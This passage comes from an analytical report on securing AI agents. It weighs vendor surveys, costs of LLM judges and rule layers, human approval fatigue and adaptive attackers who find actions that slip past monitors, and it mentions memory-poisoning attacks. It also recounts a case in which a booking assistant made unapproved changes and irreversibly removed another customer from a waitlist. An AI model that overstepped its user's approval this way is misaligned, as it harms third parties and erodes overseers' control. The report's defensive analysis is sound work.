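Microsoft also reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. The respondents were security professionals describing other people's behaviour, some of which they may never have seen, although TechTarget presents the figure as employees' own reports. *Cyber Pulse* promotes Agent 365, Microsoft's product for registering and controlling agents.

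### Policies and enforcement

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes governance, which sets policy and ownership, from security, which enforces controls. For example, a written policy against refunding gift cards is governance, while the check that makes the refund system reject those refunds is security.

Several surveys ask organisations about both the controls they deploy and the incidents they have had. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran three of them. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey for Aembit, which sells software that manages agents' access. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, paid for the survey in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, paid for the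 survey in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). All three sponsors helped write the questions.

Two other security vendors published similar research. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey from Cequence and a research firm, and TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* covers one from Check Point.

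| Survey | Respondents | Policy or plan | Enforcement or readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron, for Aembit | 228, January 2026 | 64% agree that their policies distinguish agents from people | 32% can very clearly tell agents' actions from people's |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418, January 2026 | 66% have clear guardrails that define agents' limits | 11% automatically block actions outside those limits |
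| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445, September and November 2025 | 50% have at least partly documented policies; 31% have formally adopted one | 8% say their agents never exceed their permissions |
| Lagonsin, on Cequence | 202, at firms with 1,000 or more employees | No comparable figure | 33% give agents only the access they need |
| TechInformed, on Check Point | 1,042, early 2026 | 77% have changed their security strategy at least moderately because of AI | 26% say their architecture is ready for AI or needs only minor changes |

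The enforcement figures are all lower than the policy figures, but some of the gaps depend on which answers are compared. In Baron's survey, 64% agreed strongly or somewhat that their policies distinguish agents from people, while the 32% for enforcement counts only those who chose the strongest answer. The share who agreed strongly about their policies was 30%, so there is no gap when only the strongest answers are compared.

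The same problem affects one of Baron's main findings, that confidence exceeds the controls behind it. Baron compares the 57% of respondents who were moderately or very confident that their agents had clear identities and suitable access with the 22% who applied their access rules to agents very consistently. Another 32% applied them mostly consistently, so the top two answers on consistency total 54%, close to the 57% for confidence.

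Other answers in the survey are better reasons for concern. Only 36% of respondents said agents had their own dedicated identities, while 43% reported shared accounts and 31% said agents used a person's identity. Respondents could give more than one answer. Shared accounts make it hard to trace an action to one agent. A third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, and only 20% replaced them continuously or after each use.

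Baron also asked which controls applied to high-impact or sensitive actions. Policy restrictions were the most common answer at 59%, followed by human approval at 53%. Only 32% reported checks while the agent was running, and 39% chose "logging and post-action monitoring only". It is unclear how many of that 39% had no preventive control, because respondents could choose several answers and some may have overlooked the word "only".

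To shut down an agent, about half of Baron's respondents could disable its identity, and 42% would stop the computing environment it runs in. Stopping the environment ends the agent's work but may leave its credential valid, so someone who had stolen a copy could keep using it. Only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could revoke an agent's access quickly, and 7% had no clear way to do it.

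The gap between 66% and 11% in the Token Security survey also needs careful interpretation. When an agent tries to exceed its limits, 38% of organisations require human approval and 24% log the action. If the action is held until someone approves it, as many as 49% of organisations prevent it from taking effect automatically. If it goes ahead while the request waits, the share may be as low as 11%. The published results don't make clear which figure is closer, but whether the action is held matters more to a buyer than whether the organisation has defined limits.

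Netskope (2026), another security vendor, reports that 73% of surveyed organisations have deployed AI tools but only 7% have governance that enforces policy in real time. But "AI tools" covers much more than agents, and a company that uses AI only to draft text has less need for real-time enforcement.

In a survey for the identity company Strata, 84% of organisations doubted that they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises are in time-to-trust phase as they build AI autonomy foundations* (2026). The figure measures expectations, not audit results.

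### Whether riskier agents get more controls

None of these surveys shows that higher-risk agents get more controls. The closest evidence is from the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, in which 53% of respondents said agents handled low-risk tasks alone while people reviewed higher-risk actions. Another 24% used human review for most tasks, and 13% ran agents fully autonomously.

This suggests many organisations at least intend to match human review to risk. But each respondent described a general approach, and the survey didn't compare the controls on individual agents. A retailer that reviews refunds above 100 pounds could truthfully place itself in the 53%, even if its support agent has a permanent credential for every customer account and its document assistant has a narrow one.

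Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

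People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

However, complexity is a poor measure of risk. An agent can write a compiler in a sandbox without endangering anyone, whereas a single changed line could take the retailer's live shop offline. The result suggests that supervision may not increase automatically as tasks get harder, but it doesn't show that dangerous agents get less supervision.

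Anthropic also found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, supervised it differently as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This can work well for code that someone can restore, but an interruption may come too late to stop a refund or an email.

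The sample has other limits. The 80% is a share of tool calls, not of agents, so an agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times as much as one that pays a single refund. Nearly half the calls involved software engineering. Claude had access to only part of each customer's system, so it may have missed a reviewer at a later stage. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand.

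### Differences by sector, size and region

The published surveys contain little information on how controls vary by sector or organisation size. Microsoft's usage records place 16% of active agents in software and technology, 13% in manufacturing, 11% in financial services and 9% in retail, but don't show which of those agents have controls.

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Zenity, 43% of respondents said HIPAA, the US law on health information, influences how they govern agents, more than named any other framework. Regulation evidently affects what organisations write down, but the published results don't show whether a hospital's agents also have stricter technical limits than a shop's.

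In Microsoft's study of data security, respondents in Brazil were 7 percentage points more likely than the global average to have controls on employees' use of generative AI. Those in Britain, France and Germany were 4 points less likely to have controls that identify risky users. Neither result concerns agents' own permissions.

The surveys largely leave out small organisations. Microsoft surveyed only companies with at least 500 employees and excluded education, government and non-profits, while Cequence's minimum was 1,000. A retailer with 40 staff can't tell from either survey what similar businesses do.

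### How many organisations report incidents

In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. In the Token Security survey a few months later, 65% reported an "AI agent-related" incident. Chance alone would rarely produce an 18-point gap between random samples of these sizes. The difference in wording probably explains part of the gap, because an agent that sends a customer the wrong delivery date could count as an agent-related incident but not as a security incident. The surveys may also have reached different kinds of organisation.

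The Token Security survey also lists consequences, including data exposure (61%) and financial loss (35%). These percentages probably apply only to organisations that had an incident, since the Cloud Security Alliance adds that no respondent reported zero material impact. If so, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed (61% of the 65% that had an incident).

Sponsors can make such results sound worse. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Zenity, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions and 8% said they never had. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts nearly everyone who didn't answer "never" as having a routine problem.

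Reported incidents also depend on what an organisation can detect. Only 16% of respondents to the Zenity survey were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents. In the Token Security survey, 68% were confident they could see all their agents, but 82% had discovered an unknown one in the past year.

Suppose two retailers each have ten incidents. One has good logs and finds eight, while the other has poor logs and finds two. A survey of reported incidents would make the better-monitored retailer look four times as dangerous, and anyone comparing those reports with the controls in place might conclude that monitoring causes failures.

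### An AI assistant that booked gym classes

Incidents can provide detail that surveys leave out, but only if someone publishes the cause. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant using a gym's booking system. The assistant made changes its user hadn't approved and reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal.

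ASD calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means achieving a stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. It lists factors that make such behaviour more likely, including ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software flaws, but doesn't establish which applied at the gym. Each possible cause in the table points to a different missing control.

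| Possible cause | Control that might have helped | Who could have added it |
|---|---|---|
| The gym's website displayed the booking limit, but the system behind it didn't enforce the limit | A rule inside the booking system | The gym or its software supplier |
| One customer's log-in could change another customer's place in the queue | Separate permissions for each customer | The gym or its software supplier |
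| The user asked for a place without ruling out any methods | Approval before each change | The user or the assistant's developer |
| The assistant exploited a software flaw | A repair to the flaw, or a gate on the assistant's actions | The software supplier or the assistant's developer |

ASD recommends that people review and approve what agents do, especially when other users may be affected. Approval might have prevented the harm, but only if the approval request mentioned the other customer. A user who saw only "Reserve Tuesday's class?" would probably have agreed. After an incident, investigators can identify a missing control without knowing whether it would have worked.

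The case also shows a weakness in the advice, which ASD repeats, to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk, but the agent harmed someone who hadn't chosen to use one. Meta's Rule of Two wouldn't have covered the case either, because no attacker was involved. ASD's account doesn't identify any control that limited the damage, which was probably small because the assistant could reach little more than a class timetable.

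Microsoft reports in *Cyber Pulse* that its security team found several groups using memory poisoning, an attack that plants misleading material in an assistant's stored memory to influence later answers. Microsoft doesn't report how many people this affected or which layer failed.

Incident reports also leave out cases in which a control worked. If the booking system had rejected the assistant's request, ABC News would have had nothing to report. When the retailer's gate blocks a gift-card refund, the only record is a line in a log. No one knows how many similar assistants booked classes that week without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the incident.

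### Whether controls reduce losses

The Ponemon Institute carries out an annual study of data breaches, which IBM sponsors and analyses. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Of those with an AI-related incident, 92% had inadequate access controls for their AI systems (Joos, 2026).

This sounds like strong evidence for access controls, but its meaning depends on how many organisations without such incidents also lacked them. Suppose a share p of all organisations has inadequate controls. The risk of an AI-related incident for those organisations, compared with the rest, would be:

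Relative risk = (0.92 / p) ÷ (0.08 / (1 − p)) = 11.5 × (1 − p) / p

Organisations with inadequate controls have about 5.7 times the risk of the others if they make up 67% of all organisations, the same risk if they make up 92%, and only about a third of the risk if they make up 97%. Cequence's finding that 33% of organisations give agents only the access they need is weak support for using 67%, because the two studies define good access control differently and sampled different organisations.

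The 92% may also be based on a small group. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than 20% of the 602 organisations, or at least 121, had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. If these are roughly the organisations behind the 92%, perhaps ten or a few more had adequate controls. People can also judge controls more harshly after a breach, because the breach itself may persuade them that the controls were inadequate.

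The equivalent figure a year earlier was 97%, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). Both figures cover only organisations with AI-related incidents, so the fall to 92% doesn't show that controls improved across the economy.

IBM says in its 2026 study that using AI for security "cut" the cost of a breach by almost $2 million. This figure is for AI that helps defenders, not for controls on a company's own agents, and the comparison behind it doesn't establish that the AI caused the saving. Companies that buy such tools may also have more security staff, better backups and more practice at handling breaches, any of which could reduce costs.

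IBM found in 2025 that breaches cost 670,000 dollars more on average at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, a finding repeated by Help Net Security. This comparison has a similar problem, because such organisations may supervise all their software poorly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, more than two-thirds of organisations in the 2026 study had no governance processes to limit shadow AI, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of shadow AI from that of weak security in general.

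IBM's headline figure for AI-enabled breaches is an average cost of 6 million dollars, compared with 4.99 million for all breaches. These breaches mostly involved attackers using deepfakes or AI-assisted malware, which is a different problem from securing an organisation's own agents. For example, a gate around the retailer's support agent wouldn't stop a criminal from imitating the finance director by phone.

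IBM studied only organisations that had breaches, so its data can't show how many breaches a control prevented and could even make a useful control look harmful. Suppose 100 organisations without a control have 15 breaches that cost 10,000 pounds each and five that cost 1 million pounds each, an average of 257,500 pounds per breach. In 100 similar organisations, the control prevents all the small breaches and one large one. Their total cost is 4 million pounds instead of 5.15 million, but their average breach costs 1 million pounds. A study of only the breached organisations would find that breaches cost nearly four times as much where the control was present.

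A company can get better evidence from its own agents by introducing a control in stages. The retailer could randomly assign half its emails to a support agent with a new refund gate and the rest to one with the existing controls, then compare the money lost to false refunds. Random assignment would make the two groups similar in other respects, but staff would have to check both equally carefully for false refunds. Refund fraud may be common enough to show a difference within a few months. Leaks of customer records should be much rarer, so the same trial could end with none in either group and provide almost no evidence about whether the gate prevents them.

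## How to choose a set of controls for a given agent

Most organisations have to choose controls long before they could learn from a trial which ones work. They can still choose sensibly from rough estimates if they work in a useful order. The retailer should first reduce what the agent can do, then list the harmful paths that remain. It should discard any set of controls with a missing requirement and estimate the yearly loss under each remaining set. It should then compare the costs, with not deploying the agent as one of the options.

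### From permissions to a shortlist

Removing a permission usually takes less work than guarding it, and it also works against attacks nobody has thought of. Suppose the support agent can issue refunds, store credit, discount codes and replacement orders. If customers mostly want refunds, the retailer can remove the agent's other three tools and have staff handle those requests. The retailer can also strip links and images from the agent's replies and let it write only to the address on the customer's file.

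The team then lists every remaining way harm could happen, with the source, action and result of each. One path is a stranger's email that leads to a false refund. Another is an impostor who asks for a customer's order history and gets it. A third is an honest email that the agent misreads, which involves no attacker. As with the risk profile, the team should work from the agent's credentials and tool settings, not its job description.

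Dependencies between controls reduce the number of sets to compare. Suppose an agent can run scripts, and the retailer is considering a rule in the refund system, an action gate, egress control, alerts and a person on call. These five optional controls give 32 possible sets. The gate needs egress control, because a script could otherwise bypass the gate. Alerts and the person on call are useful only together. Only 12 sets meet these conditions, so the retailer doesn't need to estimate losses for the other 20.

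### The cost formula and a worked choice

For each remaining set, the retailer can estimate:

Total yearly cost = control cost + (attacks × joint miss rate × loss per success)

The best set of controls has the lowest total of control cost and loss from attacks. Control cost includes licences, staff time, delays and false alarms. "Attacks" means harmful actions that would take effect if no control stopped them, so a hostile email that the model doesn't act on isn't counted. If an agent has several harmful paths, the team calculates the loss for each path and adds the losses together.

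A hypothetical company has an agent that proposes 200 harmful actions a year, each costing $5,000 if it succeeds. The company already has one LLM judge and could add either a second judge or a rule layer. The miss rates come from Yang's tests of layers that fail together, and the other figures are invented.

| Controls | Joint miss rate | Successes a year | Yearly loss at $5,000 each | Saving over one judge | Saving at $50 each |
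|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10.5% | 21 | $105,000 | – | – |
| Two judges | 5.2% | About 10 | About $52,000 | About $53,000 | About $530 |
| One judge and rules | 1.25% | 2.5 | $12,500 | $92,500 | $925 |

If the rules cost $20,000 a year to write and maintain, they are clearly worth buying at $5,000 per success but not at $50. They break even at about $1,080 per success. At $50, false alarms alone could cost more than the rules save. If the rules wrongly stopped 1% of 20,000 ordinary actions and each mistake took $5 of staff time to fix, the mistakes would cost $1,000 a year, compared with $925 saved.

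Adding more layers soon brings little extra benefit. In Yang's tests, adding three more judges to the rules and the first judge reduced the number of cases that every layer missed from 7 to 2 out of 560. Together, the three extra judges would save this company about $9,000 a year.

The estimates are less exact than they look in the table. With only 7 joint misses, the true joint miss rate for the judge and rules could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, which puts the yearly loss between about $5,000 and $26,000. The rules would still be the better purchase, but they might not be if the agent's work moved into an area they weren't written for. Yang's rules missed about half of the harmful actions in such an area. At that rate, they would save only about $50,000, roughly the same as a second judge.

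The company also has to compare the lowest total cost with what the agent is worth. If the agent saves $30,000 a year in staff time and the cheapest safe set of controls costs $32,500 including the remaining losses, the company should do without the agent or use a version that only writes drafts.

### How much to spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have studied a more general form of this choice. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. A company that spends an amount z gains:

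Net benefit = (v − S) × t × λ − z

Here, t is the chance that someone attacks, v is the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, and λ is the loss if it does. S is the chance that an attack succeeds after the company spends z. The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar.

For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vtλ, and it is often much less. They also found that a company shouldn't always spend most on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may cost too much. Protecting an agent that reads strangers' email and holds every key the company has could also cost too much, so taking away some of its keys may be better than trying to protect them all.

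Several of the model's assumptions fail for agents, including that even a small amount of spending reduces risk and that returns diminish smoothly. An action gate may achieve very little until the company has also paid to close the bypass paths. Controls also cannot be bought in small increments. With one judge in place, the illustrative company expects to lose $105,000 a year, so the 37% limit would allow about $38,600 of extra spending. If the only suitable rule layer cost $60,000, the company should still buy it, because it would save $92,500. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that real investments are often lumpy, but treat a smooth curve as a reasonable approximation.

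The model also covers a single period and a fixed threat. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends it to several periods and allows sudden jumps in protection. The best amount to spend now may then fall if a new technology is expected. A retailer might reasonably postpone buying an expensive detector if it expects its next AI model to resist injections much better, though it would need some other protection until then.

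Attackers can respond to what a company does, which raises the best amount to spend. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains. It finds that the original model recommends too little spending under many conditions, and that a company may rationally spend as much as the whole potential loss. Attacks can also arrive in bursts, which *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) tries to model. Bursts are likely with agents because a fraudster whose email works once has good reason to send it again.

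In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company can reduce only v, the chance that an attack succeeds. The owner of an agent can also reduce t, the chance of an attack, by limiting who can write to the agent, and λ, the loss from a successful attack, by limiting what the agent can reach. This is another reason to cut permissions before buying detectors.

### When the calculation breaks

The measured miss rates don't cover adaptive attackers. If an attacker finds one harmful action that both the judge and the rules allow, and repeats it 50 times, those 50 attacks cost $250,000. The other 150 cost about $9,400 at the measured rate, so the total is about $259,000 instead of the predicted $12,500.

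A limit on repetition helps more here than a lower miss rate. If software suspends the agent after three similar payments to one account, the attacker gets $15,000 through that account, however well the attack fools the judge. The attacker could spread payments over many accounts, so the agent also needs a daily limit on total payments.

Rare catastrophes are hard to budget for because a company can't estimate how often they happen from a few years of records. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 exposes the whole customer database and costs $50 million. With the judge and rules in place, the company has about a 1 in 400 chance of this happening in a given year. That adds $125,000 to the average yearly loss, ten times the cost of the ordinary attacks. If the true figure is one successful attack in 10,000, it adds only $12,500. How much the company should spend depends on which figure is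 right.

An average is also a poor guide if a single loss would close the company, which is why Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model. A retailer should first decide the largest loss it could survive, then reject any set of controls that allows a larger one, and then choose the remaining set with the lowest total cost. Narrow credentials, payment limits and separate backups restrict the size of a loss. Filters and judges only make losses less frequent, so a set of only filters and judges would be rejected for any agent with access to the whole database.

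### How well people review requests

Like any other control, human approval has a miss rate, which depends on how much the reviewer has to read and how often. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of what reviewers see. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. A short approval request gives the reviewer no reason to refuse, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

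They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, in one of four formats.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
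| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information more than halved the mistakes but doubled the time. The difference between the last two formats could be due to chance. Even in the best format, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, so the retailer shouldn't treat approval as a guarantee that a request is harmless.

Reviewers would probably do worse at work than the volunteers did. Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, and they finished in about 20 minutes. With a judge and rules in place, the illustrative company would have 2.5 harmful actions left among 20,000 ordinary ones, or one in 8,000. Few people would stay alert through thousands of harmless requests in a row.

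This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that the commercial agents it examined rely heavily on users' decisions, which encourages people to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

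Some users stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, some of which also involved automatic approval, the user couldn't tell from the request what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how often automatic approval causes damage.

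Fewer approval requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some reviewed each action separately. Others first wrote general rules, such as "never delete" or "ask before spending", and saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

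The rules were weak because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent most decisions back to them later. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Some may have liked what the agent proposed, since an unrequested action isn't always harmful. The result suggests that the retailer should write firm rules itself rather than let each employee choose "ask". It doesn't disprove approval fatigue, because the groups differed in more than the number of requests.

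*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which software sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The software always refuses forbidden actions, always allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Reviewing all 20,000 of the illustrative company's actions in the most informative format would take about 184 hours a year. Reviewing the 500 riskiest would take less than five hours, and if those included all the harmful ones, one in every 200 requests sent to reviewers would be harmful.

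### Controls for the three agents

The retailer's three agents need different sets of controls because their worst paths differ. The table lists the controls in the order the retailer should adopt them.

| | Document assistant | Support agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove first | Salary files; web requests; links and images in answers | Store credit, discount codes and replacement orders; replies to new addresses | Live customer data; the key to the live shop |
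| Before launch | 1. The asking employee's own permissions<br>2. Logs the assistant can't alter | 1. Refund rules and daily limits<br>2. Customer log-in and single-account credentials<br>3. A gate that refuses anything not listed<br>4. Separate identity, protected logs and automatic suspension | 1. Sandbox and egress control<br>2. Separate backups<br>3. A release system that needs a person's approval<br>4. A gate that refuses anything not listed<br>5. Separate identity and protected logs |
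| Add next | Filter for outsiders' documents | Review of unusual refunds; filter and judge for emails and replies | Package checks; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| Leave out for now | Sandbox; approval of each search | Sandbox, unless it opens attachments or runs scripts | Approval of each edit inside the sandbox |
| Don't deploy if | The supplier can't enforce employees' permissions on restricted files | Nothing outside the model limits refunds or access to accounts | No one can review releases or restore the shop |

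For the document assistant, the main task is to control what reaches the model. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend applying the user's permissions when the system retrieves documents and filtering the results before the model receives them. The assistant then can't reveal a salary file to a warehouse employee, however the employee words the request. If the assistant's vendor doesn't support this, the retailer can still use the assistant for files that every employee may read. The forged invoice needs a control outside the agent, so the accounts team should phone the supplier on a known number before changing any bank details.

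The support agent's refund limits come first because they hold even if every other layer fails. They still need an alert, because a hijacked agent with a limit of 1,200 pounds a day could pay out 438,000 pounds in a year, but only 3,600 if someone stops it after three days. Filters and judges come later because they mainly cover harms that can't be written as limits. The retailer can start with staff sending every reply and approving every refund, then let the agent issue small refunds without approval once the first four controls work.

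The cost formula matters least for the coding agent, because the agent's worst outcome could close the business. The retailer should therefore separate writing code from releasing it. The agent can read public packages and edit freely inside the sandbox, but it has only artificial customer data and no key to the live shop. A separate system releases the code after a person reviews the changes. The reviewer may miss a well-hidden back door, so the retailer still needs the separate backups and the ability to restore an earlier version. The retailer loses much of the convenience of an agent that deploys its own work, but keeps most of the help with programming.

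### How this order compares with published advice

In a September 2026 SANS Institute eBook, Rittenhouse and Johnson call default-deny on tool calls the most critical design pattern for agent security, according to Help Net Security. Default-deny means that a gate refuses every call unless a rule permits it. The support agent's gate would allow four operations, such as looking up an order, and refuse everything else, including tools that someone adds later without writing a rule for them.

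Default-deny deserves its early place, but its value depends on the rules. A simple list of permitted tools is a weak form of default-deny, as tests by Aljumaily and colleagues showed. Rittenhouse and Johnson go further, requiring a gate that checks what each call touches and what would happen if it went wrong. Help Net Security describes default-deny as the control that still works when the others fail, but this is true only if every action passes through the gate.

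The guidance also recommends collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour, starting with the riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running while the data is collected. In that month, the illustrative company would face about 16 attacks and lose about $8,600 with one judge, or about $1,000 with the judge and rules, so preventive controls should come before the baseline. A month in which every refund needs staff approval would be a good time to collect the data, although an unnoticed attack could be recorded as normal behaviour.

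In an emergency, the guidance recommends simultaneously revoking the agent's credentials and suspending its sessions, blocking its outside connections, disabling its tools, and restricting its access to data while increasing logging. A circuit breaker should do this without waiting for a person. The support agent's suspension rule applies the same idea on a smaller scale, and a retailer with no night staff needs it more than a large company does.

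AWS's *Agentic security* says that each stage of adoption inherits the security requirements of all earlier stages. AWS's AI Security Framework sorts systems into those that answer questions, those that connect to company data and those that act. The document assistant connects to data, so it needs data classification and fine-grained access control. The other two agents act, so AWS adds separate identities, narrow permissions, human approval and behaviour monitoring.

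AWS also divides the work into three phases. Identity, access control, encryption, content filters and logs come with the first prototype. Threat detection and AI-specific monitoring come before production, and automated governance and incident response come as use grows. The main difference from the table's order is that AWS puts filters in the first phase, because a company can switch on a basic filter within minutes. The retailer may as well do the same, provided it doesn't treat the filter as a reason to give the agent more access.

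Smaller firms may find even the first phase demanding. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a minimum set of controls for small and medium-sized companies that includes a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, a permission model, an audit trail, rules for human approval, an incident process and a kill switch. Most of these help a company know which agents it has and who is responsible for them. Few would stop a false refund, and the list doesn't mention egress control or backups. The paper is conceptual and includes no field test.

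Its three patterns for introducing agents may be more useful to a firm with 40 employees. A read-first agent searches and drafts but changes nothing. A prepare-and-approve agent fills in the refund for a person to confirm. A standard-case agent handles narrowly defined cases alone and passes every exception to staff. Koch and Wellbrock recommend the last pattern only after the company has stable measurements and governance, and they advise against starting with high-value payments or legal commitments.

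Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, starts by securing the whole company rather than the agent. Koch devotes the first 30 days to stronger administrator logins, safer password resets and email authentication, because smaller firms often lack round-the-clock security staff and attackers can now target them cheaply. A small retailer should probably take these steps before it builds a support agent, since otherwise a criminal could take over an administrator's account and change the agent's rules.

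### Whether a partial stack creates false confidence

A company that adopts some controls may feel safe enough to take larger risks. Suppose the controls cut the miss rate by 80%, and the company then gives the agent access to ten times as much money. Each attack is a fifth as likely to succeed, but a successful one costs ten times as much, so the expected loss doubles. An 80% cut offsets at most a fivefold increase in exposure.

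People can become overconfident in this way. Hossain and colleagues cite an interface that helped people find agents' errors faster but also made them more falsely confident. We don't know how often companies overreach after adding controls, because the adoption surveys didn't track agents' access before and after a new control. If ten times the access brings ten times the benefit, a doubled loss may be worth accepting. The danger is that the company believes its losses have fallen when they have risen.

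Refusing to use partial stacks wouldn't solve this, because a company with every layer can be overconfident too. A better answer is to tie access to measured protection. The company first decides how much it can afford to lose in a year, then calculates the most that any single success may cost:

Largest loss per success = acceptable yearly loss ÷ (attacks × highest plausible miss rate)

Suppose the illustrative company accepts a loss of $20,000 a year from 200 attacks. If it hasn't tested its controls, it should assume that every attack succeeds, so the agent may handle no more than $100 at a time. If tests put the miss rate no higher than 2.6%, the limit rises to about $3,800. Because the limit is based on the highest plausible miss rate, a short test justifies less access than a long one, and an untested control justifies no increase. AWS similarly advises that an agent should earn autonomy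 one operation at a time and lose it when the evidence changes.

The rule works only if the tests resemble real attacks, including adaptive ones. It also works better for money than for customer records, because no one can reliably price a customer's address. For records, the retailer can limit how many customers' accounts the agent may open in one session. The retailer must also be willing to lower a limit after a bad result, which may be difficult once staff depend on the agent. If the retailer changes the model or adds a tool, the agent should return to the $100 limit until it has been tested again.
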